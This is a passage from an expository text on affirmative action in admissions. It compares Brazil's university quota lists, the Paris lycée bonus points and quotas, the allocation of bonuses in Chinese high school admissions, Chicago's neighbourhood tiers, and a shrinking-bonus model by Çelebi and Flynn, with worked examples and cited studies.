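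The lists no longer combine disability with race. A Black pupil with a disability can compete on the lists for each group, but there is no list for that combination. The ministry has not created a list for every combination, which keeps the lists from becoming even smaller.

The racial lists together account for ten of the 40 seats, a quarter of the course, although the groups eligible for them make up half the state's population. These groups fill half the class only if they also win about half of the open seats. Since 2016 the law has set their shares in proportion to "the total of seats", which could mean the whole course, but the ministry's formulas apply the shares only to the reserved seats.

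The early results fit the reform's purpose. According to the education ministry's summary *Inclusão no Ensino Superior* (2025), 11,806 quota applicants won open seats in 2024 and 26,515 in 2025. Itabira Online, a local news site, gives a preliminary figure of 122,711 open seats for 2024, so quota applicants took roughly one in ten that year. Any reserved seats they would otherwise have taken went to other quota applicants.

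The true gain is probably smaller, because some of these people would have applied for an open seat under the old rules, when they had to choose. That may also help explain why the number more than doubled in a year, since applicants now risk nothing by claiming a quota.

The ministry also reports that 1,775 quilombolas were admitted through Sisu in 2024 and 2,505 in 2025. In 2025 it began to move empty seats to other applicants, with priority for those in the quotas, and filled 17,337 seats this way. That is 6.6% of everyone admitted, so a fair number of the small lists must run out of applicants.

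Aygün and Bó assumed that applicants care only about which course they get into, not about the kind of seat. This assumption suits Brazil better than India. The 2023 law gives quota applicants in social need priority for student aid, but the priority depends on opting for the quotas when applying, so applicants who then win an open seat keep that priority. This gives them one more reason to claim every disadvantage.

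### From bonus points to reserved seats

Before the 2012 law, each university could choose its own policy. Two state universities in Rio de Janeiro reserved seats from 2003, and the University of Brasília did so from 2004. Others gave bonus points instead. Miranda and colleagues describe the bonus that the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) introduced in 2009. Applicants who had spent their last seven school years in public schools got 10% added to their exam scores, and those who were also Black, brown or Indigenous got 15%.

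A score of 600 thus became 660 or 690, and a score of 700 became 770 or 805. A percentage bonus adds more points to higher scores, but this hardly matters for a course where everyone near the cutoff has a similar score. UFMG gave no bonus for low income itself and none to Black applicants from private schools. Its schooling requirement was stricter than that of the later law, which covers only secondary school.

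Miranda and colleagues cite research by Golgher and others that found the bonus achieved the intended inclusion without lowering students' performance at the university. The gap between beneficiaries and other students was smaller in their later grades than in their entrance scores. Estevan and colleagues found that Unicamp's bonus also raised public school applicants' chances of admission.

UFMG gave up bonus points because the 2012 law requires every federal university to reserve a set number of seats, which a bonus cannot guarantee, not because the points had failed. The law does not bind the three universities run by the state of São Paulo (USP, Unesp and Unicamp), which kept their bonuses for many years but now reserve seats too. Points can raise the chances of public school applicants as a whole but still leave few of them on the most competitive courses, whereas a reserved share applies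 equally to every course.

Otero's *Affirmative Action in College Education* found that the students at Brazil's public universities came to resemble the applicants more closely after the quota law. The law seems to have had its largest relative effect on people with disabilities. According to the government's booklet, 6,800 of them entered federal institutions through the quotas, and only 66 would have entered without the quotas.

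Some pupils also changed schools to qualify. A study by Mello, cited by Miranda and colleagues, found that the law increased moves from private to public schools by 29%. Most of the pupils who moved came from cheap private schools with poor teaching, so the reserved seats they later won did not go mainly to the rich.

A university in Sisu may still offer bonus points as a policy of its own. Under the 2023 ordinance, an applicant can use only one bonus, so someone with two disadvantages cannot combine bonuses for them. The bonus counts only towards the open seats. If it helps a public school pupil get an open seat, the reserved seat they might have taken is free for someone else.

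## Paris and China: bonus points set by administrators

Some Brazilian universities used to give modest bonuses, but Paris gave low-income pupils a bonus so large that it worked as near-automatic priority, and one school ended up with 83% low-income pupils. The city has since replaced that bonus with quotas and added a smaller one for pupils from less privileged middle schools. Many Chinese cities limit how many pupils can receive a bonus, so someone has to choose the recipients, and the usual methods of choosing them waste many of the bonuses.

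### A bonus larger than the spread of marks

Pupils in France move from middle school to a lycée, or high school, at about 15. *L'impact des procédures de sectorisation et d'affectation sur la mixité sociale* (Fack, Grenet and Benhenda, 2014) reports that before 2008, head teachers in Paris met to sort applications by hand, using poorly defined criteria. The city then adopted Affelnet, a computer system that matches pupils to state lycées by deferred acceptance. Each lycée ranks its applicants by their total points. In 2012, the points for general and technological courses were as follows.

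| Reason | Points |
|---|---|
| Living in the lycée's district (one of four) | 600 |
| Marks in the last year of middle school | Up to 600 |
| Means-tested scholarship | 300 |
| Brother or sister at the lycée | 30 |
| Disability | 9,999 |
| Repeating the year | 9,999 |

The points are added together. Apart from disability, the only protected attribute was low income, which the city measured by whether a pupil held a scholarship. About 17% of pupils in the last year of middle school held one. Some poor families never apply, so the measure misses some low-income pupils.

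The scholarship bonus was nominally worth half as much as the best possible marks, but it counted for far more in practice because the points for marks were bunched together. *Mixité sociale et scolaire dans les lycées parisiens* (Fack and Grenet, 2016) gives the formula for those points. The education authority first converted each subject to a common scale, with the average mark set at 100 and each standard deviation above or below it worth 10. It then added up each pupil's subject scores, gave the highest total in the city 600 points and scaled the other totals in proportion.

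If the best pupil was two standard deviations above average in every subject, or 120 on the common scale, an average pupil got 100/120 of 600 points, or 500. A pupil two standard deviations below average in every subject got 400. A scholarship added 300 points, which put that weak pupil at 700, ahead of the best pupil in the district without a scholarship. Fack and colleagues make the slightly more cautious claim that the bonus gave absolute priority over most other pupils in the district.

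With a bonus like this, a lycée in effect admits all its scholarship applicants first, in order of marks, and gives any remaining places to everyone else. The number of scholarship pupils a lycée admitted therefore depended mainly on how many applied. The exact size of the bonus hardly matters; in this example, a lycée would have admitted almost the same pupils with a bonus of 250 points as with 300.

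### Less segregation, and one school at 83%

The bonus helped reduce social segregation between the city's schools. Between 2002 and 2012, segregation among general and technological state lycées fell by more than a third in Paris, while it barely changed in the two neighbouring education authorities, Créteil and Versailles. In a presentation, Fack, Grenet and Benhenda (2014) put the fall since 2006 at 34%. The share of scholarship pupils on general and technological courses who attended the best quarter of state lycées rose from 12% in 2005 to 21% in 2012.

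Fack and Grenet isolated the effect of the bonus by rerunning the 2012 match without it, keeping every family's choices the same. They found that the bonus reduced social segregation by nearly 20%, which almost cancelled the extra segregation caused by ranking on marks. It also brought scholarship pupils into much stronger classes. Their schoolmates ranked 1.3 percentiles lower in the national exams than other pupils' schoolmates, a gap that would have been 7.5 percentiles without the bonus.

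Fack and Grenet attribute almost all of the earlier fall in segregation to the bonus, but a reduction of 20% accounts for only a little over half of that fall. The bonus may also have encouraged scholarship pupils to apply to better schools, an effect the simulation cannot capture because it holds choices fixed.

The bonus worked less well at the Lycée Turgot, in the centre of the city. Le Monde's *A Paris, un bonus ZEP pour entrer au lycée* (2018) reports that the school had to fill 83% of its entering class with scholarship pupils. Goasguen, a member of the National Assembly, puts the figure at 80% in *Question écrite n° 97847*, addressed to the education minister, and complains that pupils with averages of 14 out of 20 could not get in.

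Gale and Marian blame the 83% on points that policymakers set "somewhat arbitrarily", and compare it with a proportional share of 40%. The excess appears even greater in the French figures. In 2012, scholarship pupils made up 16% of those entering the city's general and technological state lycées, and no more than 20% in any of the four districts.

In 2017 the city replaced the bonus with a quota for each lycée, based on the share of scholarship pupils in the last year of the city's state middle schools. Charousset and Grenet (2023) explain in *La réforme d'Affelnet-lycée à Paris* that the bonus formally remained but no longer applied in the first round of the match. Scholarship pupils who missed the reserved places then had to compete without it, so a popular school could no longer fill up with scholarship pupils in the same way.

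In the 14 most privileged lycées, the average share of scholarship pupils rose from 5% in 2007 to 20% in 2020, first under the bonus and then under the quotas. The lycées Henri-IV and Louis-le-Grand chose their own pupils outside Affelnet until 2022. Their share of scholarship pupils stayed close to 10%, according to the research institute IPP (2023).

In *L'enjeu n'est pas de s'attaquer à l'élite, mais de l'élargir* (2021), an interview with Acteurs publics, Christophe Kerrero, then head of the Paris education authority, said that under the quotas the most sought-after lycées had recruited the best scholarship pupils. Their classes became more mixed by income but hardly by ability, a weakness also seen in New York.

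### Points for the pupil's previous school

In 2021 the city changed the points again to take account of the social make-up of the pupil's middle school. It measures this with a national index of social position, which gives each parental occupation a value based on how favourable its circumstances are to a child's schooling.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 9,600 for lycées in the home district | 32,640 for five nearby lycées, 17,760 for others within 40 minutes, 16,800 for the rest |
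| Marks and assessed skills | Up to 9,600 | Up to 9,600 |
| Scholarship | 4,800, but not in the first round | 600, but not in the first round |
| Middle school's average index | No points | 1,200 if below 106.1, 600 if between 106.1 and 124, otherwise 0 |

The lower threshold is the national average and the upper one is the Paris average. Every pupil at a middle school gets the same bonus, so a doctor's child at a poor school receives 1,200 points, while a scholarship pupil at a privileged school receives none. The scholarship pupil can still compete for places under the targets that replaced the quotas in 2021. The city sets a target for each lycée, and the targets are higher at the most privileged lycées.

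The new bonus is at most an eighth of the maximum for marks, whereas the old scholarship bonus was half. It is far too small to make up for living farther from a lycée than pupils who have it among their five nearby ones. Pupils get 14,880 more points for those five than for any other lycée, while the best marks and the largest school bonus together bring 10,800. Between the two outer zones, however, the difference is only 960 points, so a pupil from a poor middle school who lives in the outermost zone outranks a pupil from a privileged school in the middle zone with the same marks.

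Charousset and Grenet measure social segregation by the share of the variation in pupils' social position that lies between schools. Among general and technological state lycées in Paris, this share fell from 0.111 in 2019 to about 0.078 in 2021 and 0.068 in 2022, a total drop of 39%. Social segregation in Paris went from 15% above the average of other French education authorities to 26% below it. Segregation by exam results fell by 30% but remained the highest in France.

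Charousset and Grenet simulated the match without the bonus, again keeping families' choices fixed, and attributed between a third and a half of the improvement to the bonus and the rest to the new zones. Pupils from a whole district used to compete for a few very selective lycées. The new zones made this competition more local and made other lycées more attractive.

The reform did not apply to private lycées, which take 41% of pupils entering general and technological courses and do not use Affelnet. Across state and private lycées together, segregation fell by only 15% to 20%. By 2022, there was no sign that families were leaving for private schools. Each year, 400 to 500 pupils moved from a state middle school to a private lycée, while 600 to 700 moved the other way.

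Grenet has chaired the committee monitoring the reform since 2021, which is one reason for some caution. The Académie de Paris, the city's education authority, records that Fondapol, a think tank, published a critique of the evaluation in October 2023. The committee replied on several points, including whether the reported progress in social mixing was misleading. Still, the size and timing of the 2021 change make it hard to attribute to anything other than the reform.

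### Choosing who gets a bonus in China

Each year, only about half of China's 16 million middle-school graduates go on to high school. A 2014 national policy encouraged cities to help pupils from weaker middle schools get into the better high schools. In many cities, each high school offers bonus points to a limited number of pupils from each middle school. *Who gets the bonus?* (Dur, Kesten and colleagues) lists bonuses for 2022 that range from 20 points out of 800 in Tianjin to 50 out of 600 in Hangzhou and Zhengzhou.

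The limit prevents a repeat of the Turgot case but raises the question of which pupils should get the bonuses. Some cities let middle schools choose the recipients in advance. Others automatically give the bonuses to each middle school's highest-scoring applicants.

Suppose a high school has two places and offers one bonus of 10 points to middle school A. Three pupils from A score 88, 75 and 70, and two from middle school B score 84 and 82. This example combines several examples from Dur and colleagues.

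| Pupil who gets the bonus | Score with the bonus | Pupils admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 98 | 88 and 84 |
| 75 | 85 | 88 and 75 |
| 70 | 80 | 88 and 84 |

The pupil with 88 would get in without the bonus, and the pupil with 70 would fail even with it, so the bonus can help only the pupil with 75. Middle schools that choose in advance can give the bonus to the wrong pupil because they don't know the exam scores. The automatic method always gives it to the pupil with 88.

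Dur and colleagues propose a rule that picks the recipients during selection:

1. The high school ranks all applicants on their original scores and provisionally admits the best.
2. It gives each middle school's bonuses to the highest-scoring pupils from that school whom it has just rejected.
3. It ranks everyone again. Anyone it rejects for the first time becomes a candidate for a bonus, and it then reassigns the bonuses.
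4. It repeats this until it rejects nobody new.

In the example, the high school first admits the pupils with 88 and 84. It then gives the bonus to the pupil with 75, who displaces the one with 84.

Reassigning the bonuses matters because a pupil with a bonus can push out a stronger schoolmate. Suppose a high school has three places, and middle schools A and B each have one bonus of 10 points. A's pupils score 74 and 70, B's score 69 and 65, and a pupil from a third school scores 81. The high school first admits the pupils with 81, 74 and 70. B's bonus then raises the pupil with 69 to 79, which pushes out the pupil with 70. That pupil gets A's bonus, rises to 80 and pushes out the pupil with 74. The high school now moves A's bonus to the pupil with 74, who scored higher, and ends up admitting the pupils with original scores of 81, 74 and 69.

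Dur and colleagues prove that every rule that fills the places, treats applicants fairly and wastes no bonus in this way admits the same pupils. If a city uses the rule with deferred acceptance, pupils cannot gain by misstating their preferences.

### What the Chinese data show

The researchers studied 5,254 applicants to public high schools in a large, unnamed Chinese city in 2014. Middle schools there chose which pupils received a 30-point bonus, and pupils listed their choices about a month before the exam. A pupil could use a high school's bonus only by listing that school first.

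The researchers found that 747 pupils, about one in seven, missed a high school that they preferred to their own and could have entered with the bonus that went to a lower-scoring schoolmate. They also found signs that some strong pupils had given up bonuses so that weaker schoolmates could use them. This may have involved 3.9% of pupils at the ten strongest middle schools but none at the weakest, which would mean that the schools needing the least help made the best use of their bonuses.

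The next year, the city began giving the bonuses automatically to top scorers. Dur and colleagues used simulations to compare both methods with their own rule, with preferences estimated from a survey. The last two columns show how many more pupils from the weakest middle schools would enter the top two high schools than if middle schools chose the recipients in advance.

| Bonuses as a share of places | Bonuses that change an admission: chosen in advance | Given to top scorers | Chosen during selection | Gain for weakest schools: top scorers | Gain: chosen during selection |
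|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 11.0% | 100% | 3.9% | 10.5% |
| 40% | 11.6% | 21.8% | 98.9% | 6.5% | 14.7% |
| 60% | 25.9% | 34.4% | 95.6% | 10.5% | 7.6% |

The new rule wastes almost no bonuses, but in the last row it helps the weakest schools less than the automatic method does. This is probably because the city offered bonuses to pupils from nearly all middle schools, including the strong ones. With bonuses for 60% of places, fewer than 2% of those given to the strongest schools changed an admission when the schools chose in advance, compared with all of them under the new rule. Weak schools had been benefiting from the bonuses wasted at other schools. A city that mainly wants to help weak schools would do better to also give them a larger share of the bonuses.

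The simulations assume that everyone lists their true preferences and that bonuses apply to every choice, neither of which was true in 2014. The figures therefore do not measure how many bonuses the city actually wasted, but they are better evidence of how the methods compare.

### One bonus for very different schools

The same number of points can have very different effects at different schools in one city, partly because applicants' scores are more spread out at some schools than at others. A small bonus moves its recipients past many more applicants where scores are close together. According to Le Monde (2021), until 2020 about 95% of pupils entering the Lycée Charlemagne had an average of 15 out of 20, compared with 3% at the Lycée Henri-Bergson.

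The effect of a bonus also depends on how many applicants qualify for it. At Turgot, many applicants had the scholarship bonus. In the west of Paris, the school-based bonus had little effect after 2021, because the lycées there drew on mostly privileged middle schools, whose pupils did not receive it. A larger bonus would do little if hardly any applicants qualified. Charousset and Grenet recommend changing the zones of these lycées to include more diverse middle schools.

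Bonus points also matter only at lycées with more applicants than places. In 2022, 12 of the 42 lycées had room for everyone who applied, so a bonus could not affect who got in. At certain middle schools, fewer than 20% of pupils could enter the most popular of their five nearby lycées. At about ten middle schools, up to 15% of pupils had too few points for any of the five. Charousset and Grenet suggest making sure that each pupil's nearby lycées include one with spare places.

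Cities can adjust for some of these differences. Paris has targets for scholarship pupils at each lycée, and in 2022 the Académie de Paris updated the school-based bonuses, raising some from 0 to 600 points and others from 600 to 1,200. In Changsha and Nanchang, the size of the bonus depends on the high school. Administrators may still need to correct these adjustments as applicants change their choices. If a lycée becomes easier for one group to enter, more of that group may apply the next year, and the old bonus may then be too large.

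### Whether families understand points

Gale and Marian's claim that points are easy to explain is not based on any test with families, and the experience in Paris gives reason to doubt it. Before 2021, one of the main complaints about Affelnet was that families could not see how it calculated their points, especially those for marks. Fack and colleagues note that parents often thought the calculation corrected for differences in marking between middle schools, when it corrected only for differences between subjects.

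Parents also complained to Le Monde about an algorithm that placed their children, who had very good marks, behind scholarship pupils. Clearer publication might have helped with the first problem, but these parents seem to have understood the bonus well enough and disliked its effect.

The Chinese evidence does not settle whether quotas are easier. Hu and Zhang (2025), in *Verifiable affirmative action in Chinese high school admissions*, treat the same policy as one of reserved seats. Most of the large cities they list fill reserved and open seats in two stages, so pupils can check the result by comparing their score with each stage's published cutoff. When a city fills both kinds of seat in one stage, pupils often find the outcome confusing. For example, of three pupils admitted to a school, those with the highest and lowest scores may get open seats while the one in between gets a reserved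 seat, which looks like a mistake.

The rule proposed by Dur and colleagues could be even harder to check. A pupil would know the size of the bonus beforehand but not whether they would receive it, because that depends on everyone else's scores. This removes much of the advantage that Gale and Marian see in points.

Some Chinese cities, including Shenzhen in 2022, have switched from one stage to two for clarity. The results are easier to check, but choosing schools is harder because pupils must decide whether to list a school where they are likely to get a place in the first stage or wait for a better one in the second.

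## Chicago: many attributes merged into one neighbourhood index

Like Shenzhen, Chicago fills the seats at its selective high schools in two stages, some on score alone and the rest by group. To form the groups, the city combines six measures of each neighbourhood into one index and sorts the neighbourhoods into four tiers. Each tier gets the same number of seats. Nobody belongs to two tiers, so the rule avoids the overlaps that make other quotas hard to fill. But it reserves no seats for pupils who are themselves poor or still learning English. Chicago's records also show how much applicants' scores can shift from year to year, and Çelebi and Flynn use them to test a bonus that shrinks as more of a group is admitted.

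### Six measures and four tiers

Chicago has 11 selective high schools, and pupils can apply to up to six of them. According to Chicago Public Schools' *GoCPS Training on the Applications Process for SY 2026-2027* (2025), applicants for entry in autumn 2026 can score up to 900 points, half for their seventh-grade marks in four core subjects and half for an entrance exam. Each school gives the first 30% of its seats to the top scorers from anywhere in the city. It divides the other 70% equally among the four tiers, and each tier's 17.5% goes to the highest scorers within it.

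A pupil's tier depends only on their home address. Chicago Public Schools' *GoCPS Tier Process* lists the six measures that the city uses for each census tract, a small area for which the census publishes figures:

- median family income
- the share of single-parent households
- the share of households where English is not the first language
- the share of homes occupied by their owners
- adults' level of education
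- test results from nearby elementary schools

The city combines these into one score for each of about 800 tracts, ranks the tracts and divides them into four tiers with roughly equal numbers of school-age children. Tier 1 is the most disadvantaged and Tier 4 the least.

The tiers replaced a system based on race, which the city dropped after Supreme Court rulings in 2003 and 2007. Ron Huberman, then head of the city's schools, said the aim was to keep the schools racially diverse without considering race, according to WBEZ's *New admissions criteria for top Chicago schools*. In the first year, the schools filled 40% of their seats by score alone. Boston adopted tiers for its exam schools in 2021, WBUR (2025) reports.

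Chicago has kept its rule despite a recent challenge. In December 2023, the city's board of education said it wanted to move away from admissions policies that increase inequality and draw pupils out of neighbourhood schools. Chalkbeat's *Chicago Board of Education adopts new 5-year plan prioritizing neighborhood public schools* (2024) reports that the board's five-year plan nevertheless left school choice unchanged, after many families said they valued having different options. The shares for entry in 2026 match those Çelebi and Flynn describe for 2013 to 2017. The courts may now matter more than the board. Meltzer's *What a Supreme Court case about magnet school admissions could mean* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court took up a dispute over magnet schools in Maryland in October 2026 that could affect districts nationwide.

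### What the index can miss

If Chicago treated its six measures as separate yes-or-no attributes, there would be 64 combinations, and schools would need rules for counting pupils with several attributes. With tiers, a school needs no such rules and no special software, because it sorts its applicants into four lists and takes the best from each. The tiers also cannot overshoot as badly as the Paris bonus, which raised the share of low-income pupils at one lycée to 83%. Even if Tier 1 pupils won every seat awarded on score, they would hold 47.5% of a school's seats, provided the other tiers had enough applicants.

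The index loses information when it adds the measures together, because a neighbourhood's advantage on one can cancel its disadvantage on another. Suppose a city rates every tract from 0 to 100 for disadvantage on each measure and takes the average:

| | Tract A | Tract B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 90 | 60 |
| Single parents | 80 | 20 |
| First language not English | 10 | 95 |
| Few homeowners | 80 | 30 |
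| Little adult education | 70 | 85 |
| Weak nearby schools | 80 | 50 |
| Average | 68 | 57 |

If Tier 1 starts at 65, only tract A is in it. Tract B has one of the highest shares of households where English is not the first language, but its pupils compete for Tier 2 seats against pupils from English-speaking areas. No seats depend on language alone, or on income or any other single measure in the index. Disability is the exception. Chicago Public Schools' *Selective Enrollment Programs* explains that pupils with special education plans compete in a separate pool and that the schools aim for a set percentage of these pupils.

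The choice of measures also matters a good deal. When Chicago added the sixth one, more than 86,000 pupils changed tier, WBEZ reported.

A tier describes a pupil's neighbourhood, and the pupil's own family may differ from its neighbours. In 2017, the cutoff at Walter Payton College Prep, the most selective of the schools, was 771 points for Tier 1 and 894 for Tier 4, so a surgeon's child living in a Tier 1 tract could get in with 123 fewer points than a cleaner's child in a Tier 4 tract needed. The seats in each tier go to its highest scorers, and pupils from better-off homes tend to score higher, so the better-off families in Tier 1 probably get a disproportionate share of its seats. New York's pooled quotas have a similar weakness.

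Such a gap also gives families a reason to cheat. Axios' *Chicago leaders want to prioritize neighborhood schools* (2024) reports that the schools' inspector general accused one family of lying about its address to gain an advantage.

### Who gets into the most selective school

Çelebi and Flynn's figures for Payton show how much Tier 1 pupils depend on reserved seats. Between 2013 and 2017, Tier 1 pupils made up 17.9% of those admitted on average, and 17.5% of the seats were reserved for them. They therefore won perhaps one of the seats awarded on score each year, in a class of about 290. Tier 4 pupils made up 40.7% of those admitted, so they took more than three quarters of the seats awarded on score. Citing research by Glenn Ellison and Parag Pathak, Çelebi and Flynn say that Tier 1 has relatively few high scorers and would get a very small share of places at the top schools without reserved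 seats.

The tiers thus bring in many pupils from the poorest neighbourhoods who would otherwise miss out. Tier 1's share is still about seven percentage points below the quarter of the city's children who live there. These figures classify pupils by address, so they don't show how many Tier 1 pupils come from poor families, or how close the city has come to its original aim of racial diversity. The Manhattan Institute's *Chicago Risks Closing Some of Its Most Successful Public High Schools* (2026) credits the selective schools with broad access for low-income pupils. It is an advocacy brief defending the schools, and access could be broad across the 11 schools as a group but very limited at Payton.

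### Why the order of filling seats matters

Chicago's schools fill the score seats before the tier seats. Suppose a school has six seats, two filled by score alone and two reserved for each of two tiers. Applicants from the richer tier score 98, 95, 94 and 93, and those from the poorer tier score 96, 84, 82 and 78.

| | Score seats | Richer tier's seats | Poorer tier's seats | Admitted from the poorer tier |
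|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score seats first | 98, 96 | 95, 94 | 84, 82 | 3 |
| Tier seats first | 94, 93 | 98, 95 | 96, 84 | 2 |

Chicago fills the score seats first, so the pupil with 96 takes one of those and leaves both tier seats to others. In the reverse order, that pupil would take a tier seat, and the pupils with 82 and 78 could not outscore those with 94 and 93. Chicago's tier seats are therefore set-asides, while the reverse order would make them closer to minimum guarantees.

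At Payton, Tier 1 could lose only about one seat a year under the reverse order, because it wins so few seats on score. The order matters more elsewhere. According to Çelebi and Flynn, a study by Umut Dur, Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez found that the order used in Chicago affected where 15% of pupils went, even though the number of seats for each tier stayed the same.

Çelebi and Flynn point out that the four tiers' seats and the score seats can be filled in 120 different orders. Because nobody belongs to two tiers, the only thing that matters is whether each tier's seats are filled before or after the score seats. If every tier has enough applicants, the 120 orders can therefore produce at most 16 different results. A city could still quietly favour one tier by filling its seats after the score seats and the other tiers' seats before them, even if every tier had an equal share of the reserved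 seats.

Few members of the public would notice the effect of the processing order. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez (2020) asked 1,013 Americans to choose between pairs of reserve systems. Each participant played a member of the group with reserved seats and could earn money by picking the system that gave them the better chance of admission. They rarely chose in a fully correct way. About 40% of their choices fitted a rule that was correct except that it ignored the processing order.

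In the six-seat example, someone using that rule would prefer three seats for the poorer tier to two. But if the school filled three such seats first, with two for the richer tier and one on score, it would admit the same six pupils as it does with two seats per tier filled last. A city could therefore offer voters the larger number without admitting any more pupils from that tier. The survey used simplified choices, so Chicago parents with a child's place at stake might do better, though they would also face four tiers and several schools.

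### When points beat a quota

Payton's cutoffs show why a school might hesitate between points and quotas:

| Lowest score admitted | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Gap between Tiers 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 801 | 845 | 871 | 892 | 91 |
| 2014 | 838 | 840 | 883 | 896 | 58 |
| 2015 | 784 | 831 | 877 | 891 | 107 |
| 2016 | 769 | 826 | 853 | 890 | 121 |
| 2017 | 771 | 846 | 875 | 894 | 123 |

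When a school knows its applicants, it can replace separate quotas with bonuses, as in Chile. In 2014, Payton could have admitted the same Tier 1 pupils by giving Tier 1 applicants 58 more points than Tier 4 applicants. By 2017, it would have needed to give them 123 more. If Payton had fixed the bonus at 58, it would probably have admitted far fewer Tier 1 pupils in 2017. Under the quota, it kept their number up by accepting much lower scores.

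Çelebi and Flynn work out which of these a school should prefer in the small model from the first section. Its symbols are:

- κ, the minority group's share of all applicants. The group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.
- ω, the score of every majority applicant, which the school does not know in advance.
- x, the number of minority applicants admitted, as a share of all applicants.
- γ, the value to the school of admitting the first member of the group, in points of score.
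- β, the rate at which this value falls as more members get in.

The school wants to maximise the total score of those it admits plus γ(x − βx²/2), where x is the number admitted from the group. One more member of the group is therefore worth an extra γ(1 − βx) to the school. If β is zero, the hundredth member is worth as much as the first, and the school doesn't mind if the number varies from year to year. If β is large, a shortfall hurts more than an equal surplus helps, so the school wants a steady number. Çelebi and Flynn call β risk aversion.

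They compare the best possible bonus with the best possible quota, assuming that the school fills the quota before the open seats. On average, the bonus is better by

(κ/2)(1 − κγβ) Var(ω),

where Var(ω) is the variance of the majority's score, a measure of how uncertain it is. Points therefore beat a quota when κγβ is below 1, and the quota wins when it is above 1.

This result has two causes. In the first section's example, 40% of applicants belonged to the group. With a bonus of 0.1, the group members admitted made up 16% of all applicants when the majority scored 0.7 and 12% when the majority scored 0.8. If those two scores are equally likely, a quota with the same average admits 14% in both cases.

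With the bonus, the school admits more of the group's members when they displace people who score only 0.7, and fewer when the seats go to people who score 0.8. This timing raises the total score by κVar(ω), which is 0.001 per applicant here. Çelebi and Flynn call it positive selection.

The loss comes from the swing between 12% and 16%. As the school goes further down the group's list, each additional member has a lower score and adds less to diversity, so the school gains less from two extra percentage points in one year than it loses from two fewer in another. A quota avoids this loss, which equals (κ/2)(1 + κγβ)Var(ω). Çelebi and Flynn call this the guarantee effect.

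Two schools could both consider 0.1 the right bonus on average and still need different policies. If γ is 1/3 and β is 5 at one school, κγβ is about 0.67 and the loss is 0.0008, which is less than the gain, so that school should use points. If γ is 0.625 and β is 6 at the other, κγβ is 1.5 and the loss is 0.00125, so it should use a quota. Little is at stake in either case because the majority's score varies so little. Greater uncertainty would make the choice more important but would not change which policy is better.

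When the majority's score changes by 0.1, the number admitted with a fixed bonus changes by 4% of all applicants if the group's size, κ, is 0.4, but by only 1% if κ is 0.1. Bonus points are therefore safer for small groups, at least in this model, where all majority applicants have the same score. Filling the quota after the open seats works like a bonus here, so by the same condition a school should fill the quota first only if κγβ is at least 1.

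Fixed bonuses can also go wrong when the exam's difficulty changes. Vietnam gives bonus points to disadvantaged university applicants. In 2017, its entrance exams were unexpectedly easy, and some top scorers did not get into the universities they wanted. Çelebi and Flynn cite the public anger that followed as an example of the risk.

### A bonus that shrinks

Their alternative, which they call an adaptive priority mechanism, gives a group's members a bonus that depends on how many of them the school is already admitting. In one of their examples, the school has places for half its applicants, and scores run from 0 to 1. The bonus is 1 until the group's admitted members make up 10% of all applicants, 0.1 until they make up 25%, and 0 after that.

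With 20 applicants, ten seats and scores out of 100, the group's best two members get 100 extra points, the next three get 10, and the rest get none. The 100-point bonus works as a quota of two, since nobody else can outscore a pupil who has it. The 10-point bonus works as an ordinary bonus, and giving the rest no points ends the preference once the group holds half the seats.

Suppose the group has eight applicants, with scores of 84, 80, 78, 74, 72, 70, 60 and 55. The other 12 applicants have 95, 93, 91, 89, 87, 85, 83, 81, 79, 77, 70 and 65. The school ranks the group's members among themselves, gives each the bonus for their position, and then ranks all 20 applicants together. The group's adjusted scores are 184, 180, 88, 84, 82, 70, 60 and 55, and its four highest-scoring members get in.

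The table shows how many the school would admit in this year and in two others, when the group's scores are higher or lower and everyone else's are the same:

| Group's scores | Score alone | Fixed bonus of 10 | Minimum guarantee of four | Three-step bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 higher | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 lower | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In the good year, the fixed bonus gives the group more than half the seats, although the group no longer needs help, while the three-step bonus changes nothing. In the bad year, the fixed bonus fails completely. The guarantee admits four people, with scores of 64, 60, 58 and 54, and the three-step bonus admits only the first two. Which result is better depends on what the school wants, and a school that wants to admit more than two could make the first step longer.

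The best bonus in Çelebi and Flynn's model falls steadily, without steps, as the school admits more of the group. When the school has admitted a number y from the group, the bonus equals γ(1 − βy), the value to the school of admitting one more member. For the school with γ at 1/3 and β at 5, the admitted group members make up 15.2% of all applicants when the majority scores 0.7 and 12.8% when it scores 0.8. The number admitted still depends on the group's scores, but less than under a fixed bonus.

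To set this bonus, a school has to know its own preferences well enough to state how many points of score it would give up for one more pupil from a group, at every level of representation. Few school boards have ever had to state this. The school does not have to predict next year's scores, as Chile's programmes would have to for their bonuses. If school boards can state their preferences, the bonus also works in a citywide match by deferred acceptance, and pupils cannot gain by misstating theirs.

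Çelebi and Flynn think a school could explain the policy to families with a small table of bonuses, and that this might be simpler than explaining a quota and its processing order. They have not tested this with families. Unlike with a fixed bonus, pupils could not work out their adjusted scores before the results came out, because they would need to know how many members of their group had scored higher.

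### The estimate for Chicago

Çelebi and Flynn tested the idea on applications to Payton from 2013 to 2017. They had to guess what Chicago wants. They assumed that the city values the average score of those admitted, minus a penalty that grows as each tier's share moves away from 25% in either direction:

average score − 209.5 × Σ |x_t − 0.25|^2.11,

where x_t is the share of seats held by tier t. They chose the two numbers, 209.5 and 2.11, to fit the assumption that 17.5% per tier was the best size the city could have picked for its reserved seats.

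The best shrinking bonus for this formula is the same for every tier:

| Share of seats the tier already holds | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 128 | 108 | 90 | 74 | 58 | 39 | 20 | 0 |

A tier gains an advantage over the others only if fewer of its members get in, so the city would not have to name a favoured tier. Çelebi and Flynn hope this would make the policy easier for the public to accept.

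On the formula's scale, Chicago's actual rule scores 874.8 points and the shrinking bonus scores 876.9, a gain of 2.1 points. This gain is equivalent to removing 37.5% of the 5.6-point penalty for unequal tiers under the actual rule. It is also 2.3 times the 0.9-point gain from the 2012 reform, which raised each tier's share from 15% to 17.5%.

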